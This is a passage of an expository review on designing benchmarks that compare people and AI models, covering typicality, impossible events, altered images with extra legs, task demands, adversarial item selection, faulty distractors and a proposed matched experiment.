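Untypical items might trouble models more than people because such items are rarer in the models' training data, which contain far more dogs with four legs than with five. The usual answer also acts as a distractor, like the false groups in word puzzles. People have mostly seen four-legged dogs too, but they can look at the picture again.

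Typicality and word frequency are different properties. "Chicken" is a common word, but few people would call a chicken a very typical bird. If the untypical items in a test also have rarer names, a model that does poorly on rare words will seem to be affected by typicality.

Misra and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring how probable a model found the word "bird" after "A robin is a", so that the frequency of "robin" did not directly affect the result. For models of that time, such as BERT and GPT-2, these probabilities correlated with Rosch's ratings at only 0.24 to 0.41. A much simpler program that only counted sequences of up to five words did about as well as some of the smaller models. The models also separated typical from untypical items less sharply than people did. A benchmark designer would want the opposite, but this comparison is between probabilities and ratings,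 so it is only weak evidence of whether models or people would make more mistakes.

### Impossible events that fit the topic

A more demanding test is whether a model can distinguish an unlikely event from an impossible one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compares sentences that differ in a single word. In one set, the sentences begin "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and end with a typical word ("doctor"), a possible but untypical one ("patient" or "guest"), or an impossible one ("medication" or "stamp"). "Doctor", "patient" and "medication" are related in meaning to the rest of the sentence, while "guest" and "stamp" are not.

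A model was right if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one, so random guessing would score 50%. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among 40 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The example words stand for the types of ending.

| Possible ending | Against "medication" | Against "stamp" |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor (typical, related) | 86–98% | 95–100% |
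| Patient (untypical, related) | 69–79% | 87–99% |
| Guest (untypical, unrelated) | 17–43% | 68–85% |

Every model did worse than chance when the possible ending was unrelated and the impossible one was related. In the Mandarin version, accuracy on this comparison was between 22% and 50%. Larger models were no better, and the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had the lowest English score.

Word frequency and the endings' relatedness to the sentence also affected how well models did. With a related impossible ending, Llama-3.1-8B scored 98% when the possible ending was typical, 79% when it was untypical, and 31% when it was both untypical and unrelated to the sentence. Models did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common. Typicality, as measured by people's plausibility ratings, still had an effect after Michaelov and colleagues controlled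 for frequency and relatedness.

The models could have failed even if they had learned that medications can't discover cures, because a sentence's probability also reflects how common its words are and how well they fit the topic. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this kind of knowledge in models' internal activity. They recorded the activity on pairs of sentences, such as a probable one and an impossible one, averaged the differences, and used that average to classify new pairs.

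For models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method reliably separated the same kind of misleading sentences on which probabilities failed. In another comparison, 5% of people judged it possible that someone was about to "clean a cloud". Gemma-2-9B's internal activity gave an estimate of 9%, while its sentence probabilities gave 57%. The internal activity therefore contained information that the probabilities obscured. It is less clear whether the model would use that information when answering a question, although adding the average difference to a model's activity shifted its writing towards stranger events.

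People would probably do well on these sentences. On average, they rated the impossible English ones as less plausible, and *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that people can distinguish probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. But Michaelov and colleagues did not ask people to choose between the two sentences in each pair, so the size of the gap between people and models is unknown. They also tested only base models, which have had no training in following instructions. A chat model might easily answer a direct question about whether a medication can discover a cure.

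### Larger categories and their typical members

Typicality also interacts with category size. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of everyday things, such as dogs or drinking glasses. They identified the most and least readily named members of each of 187 categories, then gave eight models a sentence of the form "X is a type of Y" for each of the two. A model was right if it assigned a higher probability to the sentence about the more readily named member.

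| Kinds that people commonly named | Average of eight models | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 59% | 73% |
| 6 to 10 | 61% | 68% |
| More than 10 | 49% | 61% |

The models always chose between two sentences, so a lower chance of guessing correctly can't explain their lower scores for large categories. Pedrotti and colleagues suggest that small categories have one member that stands out, while large ones have several that are about equally prominent. In line with this, the models averaged 61% when people had named one member much more readily than the other, and 47% when the difference was small.

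However, the fall varied by model. For three of the eight models, scores on the smallest and largest categories were within 3 points of each other. Each group has about 62 categories on average, so a single model's score is uncertain by roughly 12 points either way.

It is also unclear whether typicality caused the fall. How readily people name something is related to how typical they think it is, but the researchers did not collect typicality ratings. They compared the probabilities of whole sentences, so a member with a common name had an advantage however typical it was. They also did not give people the same two-way choices. People, too, might hesitate between two kinds of dog that come to mind about equally easily, which would make large categories harder for everyone. Testing people on the same pairs, with names of similar frequency, would settle both points.

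### Photographs that take longer to recognise

*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) measures the difficulty of photographs by how long people need to look at them. The researchers showed each image for 17 to 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, then covered it with a pattern to stop people from processing it further. Viewers chose the object's name from a list of 50, with no time limit. An image's *minimum viewing time* is the shortest exposure at which most viewers got it right.

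The researchers collected about 200,000 answers on 4,771 images from two benchmarks, ImageNet and ObjectNet. Images that people recognised quickly accounted for nearly 90% of performance on these benchmarks, so an overall score is a poor measure of performance on hard images. Most models' accuracy dropped steeply as the minimum time people needed to recognise an image increased, and CLIP models were the least affected.

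People who had 10 seconds remained accurate on hard images. The design of the online experiment partly guaranteed this result, because an image counted as needing 10 seconds only if most viewers recognised it in that time. A laboratory test in which twelve other people saw 200 images is better evidence. With 10 seconds, they were almost perfect even on the hardest images.

This shows difficulty that falls on models and not on people who have enough time to look, but it doesn't isolate typicality. Images that people recognise slowly often show untypical objects, but the objects may also be dark, blurred or partly hidden. Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between viewing times and existing labels for features such as pose and lighting. A test of typicality would need separate ratings of how typical each object is, and equally clear photographs of typical and untypical ones.

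ObjectNet consists of photographs that people took of household objects in their homes, from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. An overturned chair is still a typical chair, so it is mostly the view that is untypical, not the object. People needed about the same viewing times for ObjectNet images as for ImageNet images and were about equally accurate on both. Models did worse on ObjectNet, and the difference was larger for images that needed long viewing times.

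Benchmark designers hope for that pattern, but Mayo and colleagues had cropped the images closely around the objects, so their result concerns unusual views more than unusual backgrounds. A researcher could find out why a model fails on an overturned chair by photographing the same chair upright in the same light. If the model names it correctly, it can recognise the chair upright but not from the original angle.

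### Animals with an extra leg

Altered pictures give the most direct comparison, because people and models can see the same object with and without the change. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of 91 animals in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, making three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns. Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made no mistakes on a set of unaltered pictures. They averaged 2% accuracy on the altered animals, and 94% of their answers gave the usual number of legs.

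Vo and colleagues tested 78 people on the animals, varying the viewing time. *CounterCount* tested people on a wider range of objects, using 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures.

| Test | Solver | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra legs | People, 0.2 seconds | 93% | 50% |
| Extra legs | People, 2 seconds | 100% | 94% |
| Extra legs | Five models | 100% | 2% |
| *CounterCount* | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
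| *CounterCount* | 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |

People also rely on expectation when they get only a glimpse. When they saw the altered animals for 0.2 seconds, they gave the usual number of legs for about a third of them, but with 2 seconds they mostly counted correctly.

In *CounterCount*, the human-model gap grew from 7 points on ordinary pictures to 48 on altered ones. Every question had four options, so lucky guesses can't explain the change. The human score is somewhat inflated because it uses the majority answer of 25 people for each picture. But Vo and colleagues scored people individually, and their scores still fell only 6 points on altered pictures after a 2-second look.

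Newer models have improved unevenly. On the tests by Vo and colleagues, GPT-5 answered correctly on 85% of the altered chessboards but only 5% of the altered animals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that, across several kinds of altered image, GPT-5 scored 47%, compared with 78% on the originals, and that most models' errors matched the expected answer. In *CounterCount*, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but scored 47.5% on altered ones, below the open model Gemma-4-31B (64.6%).

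Alzahrani and colleagues measured these scores with reasoning switched off. When they switched it on for four open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only about 4 points. They did not do the same for the two closed models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so the size of the gap for leading models that reason before answering remains uncertain.

A five-legged dog is also a more extreme case than a penguin. Almost no real dog has five legs, and the question has one familiar wrong answer, four. A model could fail on such pictures and still recognise penguins as reliably as robins.

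### Did the models see the extra leg?

A wrong count could come from missing knowledge about the animal, from an inability to see or count the legs, or from giving the usual number without checking the picture. Missing knowledge is unlikely, because the models named the animals in the unaltered pictures and gave the right number of legs. But these correct answers don't show that the models can count, because a model could answer "four" from memory.

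In *CounterCount*, 77% of the errors on altered pictures were the usual number. A model that merely counted badly would make more varied mistakes, so these errors suggest that models were answering from expectation. Models gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

Models also had trouble counting. Their accuracy on altered pictures dropped from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Vo and colleagues then showed models examples of altered animals and told them to expect an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, so expectation had caused much of that model's failure. With the same help, o4-mini gave the usual number in only 13% of its answers, down from 97%. But its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8% because it now gave other wrong numbers, which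 is a further sign of weak counting.

Removing the backgrounds also had mixed results. Across all the tasks, the five models gave the usual answer about 41 percentage points less often. Correct answers made up for about half of that drop, and different mistakes made up for the other half. The backgrounds had made the models more likely to answer from memory, but the models still often miscounted without them.

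Vo and colleagues checked whether the extra leg was visible to LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, by training a simple classifier on the output of its vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time, but the full model was right only 50% of the time and almost always answered "four". Vo and colleagues conclude that the language component overrides what the encoder detects. However, the classifier may have had an easier task. If the extra legs left traces of digital editing, it could have learned to spot those instead of counting legs.

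The same model scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, a task with no usual number. Expectation alone therefore can't explain its poor result on animals.

Models that locate each part before counting did much better. Moondream-2B, a small model that marks the position of every object it counts, scored 74% on the altered animals. Molmo-72B scored 90% on the animals for which it marked positions. The pictures therefore contained enough information to count the legs, but most of the models could not use it when asked. Telling the five larger models to locate each leg and then count raised their average by less than a point.

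A stronger control would show the same models an invented creature with no usual number of legs, drawn as clearly as the dogs. A model that counts five legs on the creature but reports four on the dog is relying on expectation, while one that fails on both has trouble seeing or counting the legs.

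## How can a designer tell whether the intended ability is being measured?

To tell whether a test measures the intended ability, a designer has to rule out other reasons for a gap between people and models. This requires several versions of the same items, each answered by both people and models. A test has *construct validity* if its scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure. A high human score doesn't guarantee this. For example, people can count the legs on a five-legged dog, but a model that answers "four" from memory may still be able to count.

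*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that weak links between tasks and the abilities they are meant to measure lead to poorly supported scientific claims. Lucky guesses, prompt length and competition between candidates can weaken that link. A gap between human and model scores can also arise because people and models worked under different conditions, the designer kept items that a model had failed, or the items are faulty.

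### Did people and models face the same task?

A solver can have an ability and still fail a test of it. Psychologists call the ability *competence* and what the solver does on a given occasion *performance*. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, give the example of counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A language model may receive the word as three fragments, "str", "aw" and "berry", so its failure is more like poor eyesight than poor counting. People also make errors that don't reveal a missing ability. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though they know the story is about Noah.

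In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue that researchers often overlook such obstacles when a model fails. They describe a second bias, which is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem because people solve it differently.

Nested sentences show how much test conditions can matter. In "The dogs that the girl near the trees feeds are hungry", a solver has to match "feeds" with "girl" and "are" with "dogs". Earlier research had found models less reliable than people on such sentences, but the people had received instructions and substantial training, and the models neither. When Andrew Lampinen (2024) gave large models a short prompt containing much less than the people's training, the models did better than the people had, even on more deeply nested sentences. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people may not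 have beaten chance on the difficult sentences at first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that people often get practice trials and attention checks, while models get only the question.

Extra task demands also affect some models more than others. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same abilities, including analogical reasoning and judgements of grammar. Models scored lower with the more demanding methods, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A harder format can therefore widen the gaps between models' scores without measuring the ability any better. Presenting 160 passages in one list seems to have added such a demand for Llama-3.1-8B, which found more of the right passages when it saw them in small groups.

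Coping with a task demand can be part of the ability being measured. Researchers have argued over this for puzzles such as "abcd becomes abce, so what does ijkl become?", where most people answer "ijkm". Webb, Holyoak and Lu had reported that GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of these puzzles. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then changed the order of up to 20 letters, printed the new alphabet with each puzzle, and tested 263 people and three GPT models. In other versions, they replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people's scores stayed high while the models' fell sharply. On more complex puzzles, both groups did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet.

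In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb and colleagues argued that the failures arose because a solver has to count to find each letter's place in the new alphabet, and language models are bad at counting. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code matched or beat people on the types of puzzle where turning letters into numbers helps.

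Lewis and Mitchell answer that the solver only has to understand what "next" means in an unfamiliar alphabet, and doesn't need to know that "b" is now the sixth letter. They changed the alphabet to test that understanding. They had also asked the models to name the next or previous letter, and where letters had moved, GPT-4 named the next one correctly every time and the previous one 97% of the time. This weakens the counting explanation, since GPT-4 could take a single step without code, though a whole puzzle requires several steps and a rule to connect them.

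The two sides disagree partly about what the test should measure. If the ability is solving analogies by any means, using code is fair and the shuffled alphabet is an obstacle. If it is applying a familiar idea in an unfamiliar setting, the shuffled alphabet is needed to test it. A designer can avoid this argument by stating beforehand which demands are part of the ability. For example, searching a long list is part of choosing a tool from a catalogue of 160, but not part of knowing Korean spelling.

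Some demands of a test clearly have nothing to do with the intended ability, such as the order of the answers in a test of analogy. When Lewis and Mitchell asked which of two stories was more like a third, GPT-4 got 18 out of 18 right with the correct story first and 13 out of 18 with it second. People scored 78% either way. The difference for GPT-4 comes from only five stories, but checking for an order effect takes little work and can be done on any benchmark with answer options.

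### Were the items chosen because a model failed them?

Selecting items can create a gap between two equally able solvers. Suppose people and a model each get 80% of a large set of questions right, and their errors are unrelated. On 16% of the questions, people are right and the model is wrong, so a benchmark made of those questions would put people at 100% and the model at 0%. On another 16% the reverse is true, and a benchmark made of those would reverse the scores. If the errors were random slips, people and the model would each score about 80% on a second attempt at either benchmark. If each always failed the same questions, the gap would remain, but it wouldn't show how they compare on the questions the designer left out.

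Designers usually select less severely. *Adversarial filtering* removes the items that a chosen model, called the adversary, finds easy. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a version called AFLite. AFLite uses the adversary to turn each item into a list of numbers, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and removes items that a large enough share of the classifiers get right. It repeats this process until few easy items remain.

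They tried 18 models as adversaries on four datasets, including MNLI, in which the solver decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary. Chance is about 33%.

The filtering was unfair to the model used as the filter. Almost every model dropped several places in the ranking when it was used this way, and none rose. In a related method, which WinoGAViL also used, people write items to fool a particular model. On two rounds of a dataset made this way, the target model scored well below chance. A model that merely lacked the ability would score about at chance, so the selection itself must have lowered the target model's score.

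The filtered sets were harder for nearly all models, not just the adversary, which counts in the method's favour. Some reshuffling of the rankings was also to be expected, because rankings become less stable when scores bunch near chance. Phang and colleagues consider the method usable if researchers test a wide range of models and don't use the adversary to measure difficulty.

This defence doesn't show that the items are easy for people. Stronger adversaries left more items on which the original annotators had disagreed, and the researchers could not tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Every good model will be marked wrong on a mislabelled item, so a set may be harder for all models only because more of its labels are wrong. Items that divide people can still be useful, but a fair score would compare a model's answers with the whole spread of human answers.

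Testing people after the selection gives a more direct check. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, used 9,347 human responses and the answers of ten models to estimate each solver's skill and each question's difficulty. In their model, which comes from educational testing,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

where β is the solver's skill, θ is the question's difficulty and γ is how sharply the question separates skilled solvers from unskilled ones. A plain failure rate can't make these distinctions. "What is a capital of Georgia?" may have as many failures as a hard but clear question, because Atlanta and Tbilisi are both right. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) rejects plain failure rates for a similar reason, since an item that only weak models fail is easier than one that strong models also fail.

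Sung and colleagues then compared how likely above-average people and above-average models were to answer correctly. People were ahead by 17 percentage points on the team's own dataset and by 9 on another. Models were ahead by 5 and 12 points on the remaining two, although one of these, Bamboogle, was designed to be hard for models. Models had been ahead on both since 2022, so a dataset that is harder for models than for people when it is released may not stay that way for long.

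To guard against ambiguity, the measure also reduces a question's score when skilled people differ in their chances of answering it correctly. The reduction is only about a tenth even for the dataset with the most disagreement, so an ambiguous question with a large gap would still receive a high score.

### Are the added options really wrong?

Attempts to make a benchmark harder can introduce faults. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Language models checked the questions against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions, such as having one right answer and plausible wrong ones. In seven of the benchmarks, over 90% of the questions appeared to break at least two rules.

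Ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more rules for writing questions and 83% on the rest. The badly written questions may also cover harder material, so bad writing may not explain the whole difference. Removing those questions still changed the ranking, moving Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first.

The audit also compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4-Turbo had written extra wrong options. The ten models' average fell from 79% to 63%. But the share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but one of the added options is "does not change", which is also correct, so a solver who knows the answer can choose it and get no credit.

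These faults could account for part of the 16-point fall. If solvers who knew the answer chose evenly between two right options, a 12-point rise in the share of such questions would lower scores by up to 6 points.

But the model-written options may not be worse than the originals. MMLU-Pro has up to nine distractors per question instead of three, so each question has about three times as many chances of containing a bad one. If every distractor were as likely to be faulty as those in MMLU, and faults were independent, the share of questions with an implausible distractor would rise from 7% to 1 − 0.93³, or 20%. The share with a second correct answer would rise from 10% to 27%. The audit found lower rates for both. The calculation is rough, because MMLU-Pro also replaced many questions, but it suggests that a long list needs more checking, whoever writes the options.

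The judges are also imperfect. The best single judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of decisions about the writing rules, but a judge that never reported a fault would have agreed on 74%. The rise from MMLU to MMLU-Pro is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Language models can only partly repair faulty questions, according to a test by Balepur and colleagues. They asked three models to correct questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and gave them lists of the questions' faults. The share of questions that broke at least two rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new fault.

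If the added options include a second correct answer, this would normally lower people's scores as well as models'. It lowers only models' scores if people never see the added options, as with the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro.

### What do the wrong answers reveal?

Most benchmarks record only whether an answer is right, but the particular wrong answer can help to explain a failure. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, analysed the probabilities that 189 language models gave to every option in 31,554 questions. They built on the *nominal response model*, which dates from 1972:

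P(option k) = e^(a_k θ + c_k) / (the sum of the same expression over all options)

Here θ is the solver's ability, c_k is how attractive option k is in general, and a_k is how that attractiveness changes with ability. The formula is Luce's rule with strengths that depend on the solver. The table uses invented values of a (1, 0 and −1) and c (0, 0.5 and −0.5) for the three options in a question that asks which object contains most of the solar system's mass.

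| Ability | The Sun (correct) | Jupiter | The Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (θ = −2) | 2% | 26% | 72% |
| Middle (θ = 0) | 31% | 51% | 19% |
| High (θ = 2) | 81% | 18% | 1% |

The wrong answers "Jupiter" and "the Moon" both score zero, but a solver who picks Jupiter probably knows more. Across the real questions, recording which wrong option a model preferred roughly doubled the information about its ability. Fei and colleagues also ranked models from their wrong answers alone, and this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from all the data.

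Their full model also estimates how strongly each language model prefers certain positions, how concentrated its probabilities are, and what it falls back on when a question is too hard. It predicted which option a language model would choose 70.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the best method based only on right and wrong answers. Leaving out the position preferences lowered its accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. But the questions had 2 to 10 options, and position may matter more in lists of a hundred.

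A designer can use these statistics to find distractors that no solver chooses and items that may be faulty. If stronger solvers choose a distractor more often than weaker ones do, it may be a second correct answer, or the answer key may be wrong. Strong models can also choose the same distractor because they share a misconception, so a person still has to check the item.

The analysis can't yet show which distractors are harder for models than for people, because all 189 test-takers were models. The models also answered without step-by-step reasoning, and a single ability scale can't separate knowing an answer from finding it in a list. With human answers to the same questions, a designer could look for distractors that models choose much more often than people of the same overall ability do.

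### An experiment that separates the explanations

Suppose a designer wants to test whether solvers can match a description to an everyday object, and suspects that longer lists of candidate objects make this harder for models than for people. One description is "a tool for pulling the cork out of a bottle", and its target is a corkscrew. The designer writes 200 such descriptions and keeps them all, regardless of how the models score.

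For each target, the designer draws 31 related distractors, such as other kitchen tools, at random from a large pool, and 31 unrelated ones, such as a trombone or a pillow. Before testing, several people separately check each distractor and replace any that could also be correct. With the target, the first three distractors make a list of N = 4, the first seven make N = 8, the first fifteen make N = 16, and all 31 make N = 32. Each larger list contains the smaller ones, and the description and target never change. The unrelated lists are the same length but have far fewer distractors that compete with the target, like the unrelated options in answer pooling.

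This gives 1,600 versions, eight for each target. If 160 people each answer 50 questions and never see the same target twice, every version gets five human answers, and every combination of list length and distractor type gets 1,000. People have no time limit, and the designer records how long they take. Each model answers every version five times, with and without reasoning, and the designer records how many tokens it uses. People and models get the same instructions and practice questions, and every list appears in a new random order. *CogGym* (2026) shows that matched comparisons are practical on a much larger scale, with 50 models and human responses from 258 experiments.

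To test the effect of length, the designer pads some four-option lists with irrelevant text until they are as long as the 32-option lists. The designer needs at least two kinds of padding, because HyperCLOVAX's score depended heavily on what the padding contained. A smaller group of people also sees the padded lists.

The designer also writes down predictions before seeing any results for the longer lists. For a model that scores 90% with four options, the accounts of choosing described earlier give these figures:

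| How the solver chooses | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows or guesses | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Bell-curve noise | 82% | 74% | 64% |
| Equal rivals (Luce) | 79% | 64% | 47% |
| Lowest average for a fixed-score chooser | 78% | 59% | 34% |

With 1,000 answers, each measured score is uncertain by about 3 points either way, or somewhat more because the answers share targets. This is precise enough to tell the accounts apart at 32 options but not at 8. The lower limit is less certain because it depends on the model's true score with four options. The limit with 32 options would be 27% if that score were 88%, and 42% if it were 92%.

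The designer also needs a separate prediction for people. If people score 98% with four options and choose by Luce's rule among equal rivals, they should score 83% with 32, and the rule alone would widen their lead over the model from 8 points to 36. To show that long lists are especially hard for models, the designer has to find that the model falls further below its prediction than people fall below theirs.

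| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Raw scores fall, but chance-corrected scores stay level | Fewer lucky guesses |
| Padding a four-option list lowers the score as much as adding 28 options | Prompt length |
| Related distractors lower scores along a predicted curve, and unrelated ones barely do | Competition, with no change in how the solver chooses |
| The model's score falls below the fixed-score limit, or depends on the target's position | The model chooses differently from longer lists |
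| The gap shrinks when the model gets practice questions or is allowed to reason | Unequal task demands |
| Skilled people and strong models choose the same "wrong" option | A faulty item |
| The model fails with few unrelated options and without any options, while people succeed | A lack of the named ability |

The designer can also test for selection by picking the 50 descriptions on which one model made the most errors in its first two attempts, then comparing people and models on fresh answers to those 50. If the gap is large for that model but not for others, the selected descriptions mostly reflect that model's peculiarities. If the gap disappears even for that model, its original errors were mostly chance.

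Response times help explain why human accuracy stays flat as options are added. If people stay at 98% accuracy but take six times as long with 32 options, they are probably checking the candidates one by one, and a fair comparison would use a model that can do the same.

In the version without options, solvers read the description and write the name of the object. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommend such questions because picking an answer and producing one are different skills. Graders decide whether to accept alternatives such as "wine opener" without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. A different group of people has to answer this version, because anyone who has seen the list has seen the target. If a model writes "corkscrew" here but picks the bottle opener from a list of 32, it can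 identify the object from the description, and its difficulty is in choosing from the list.
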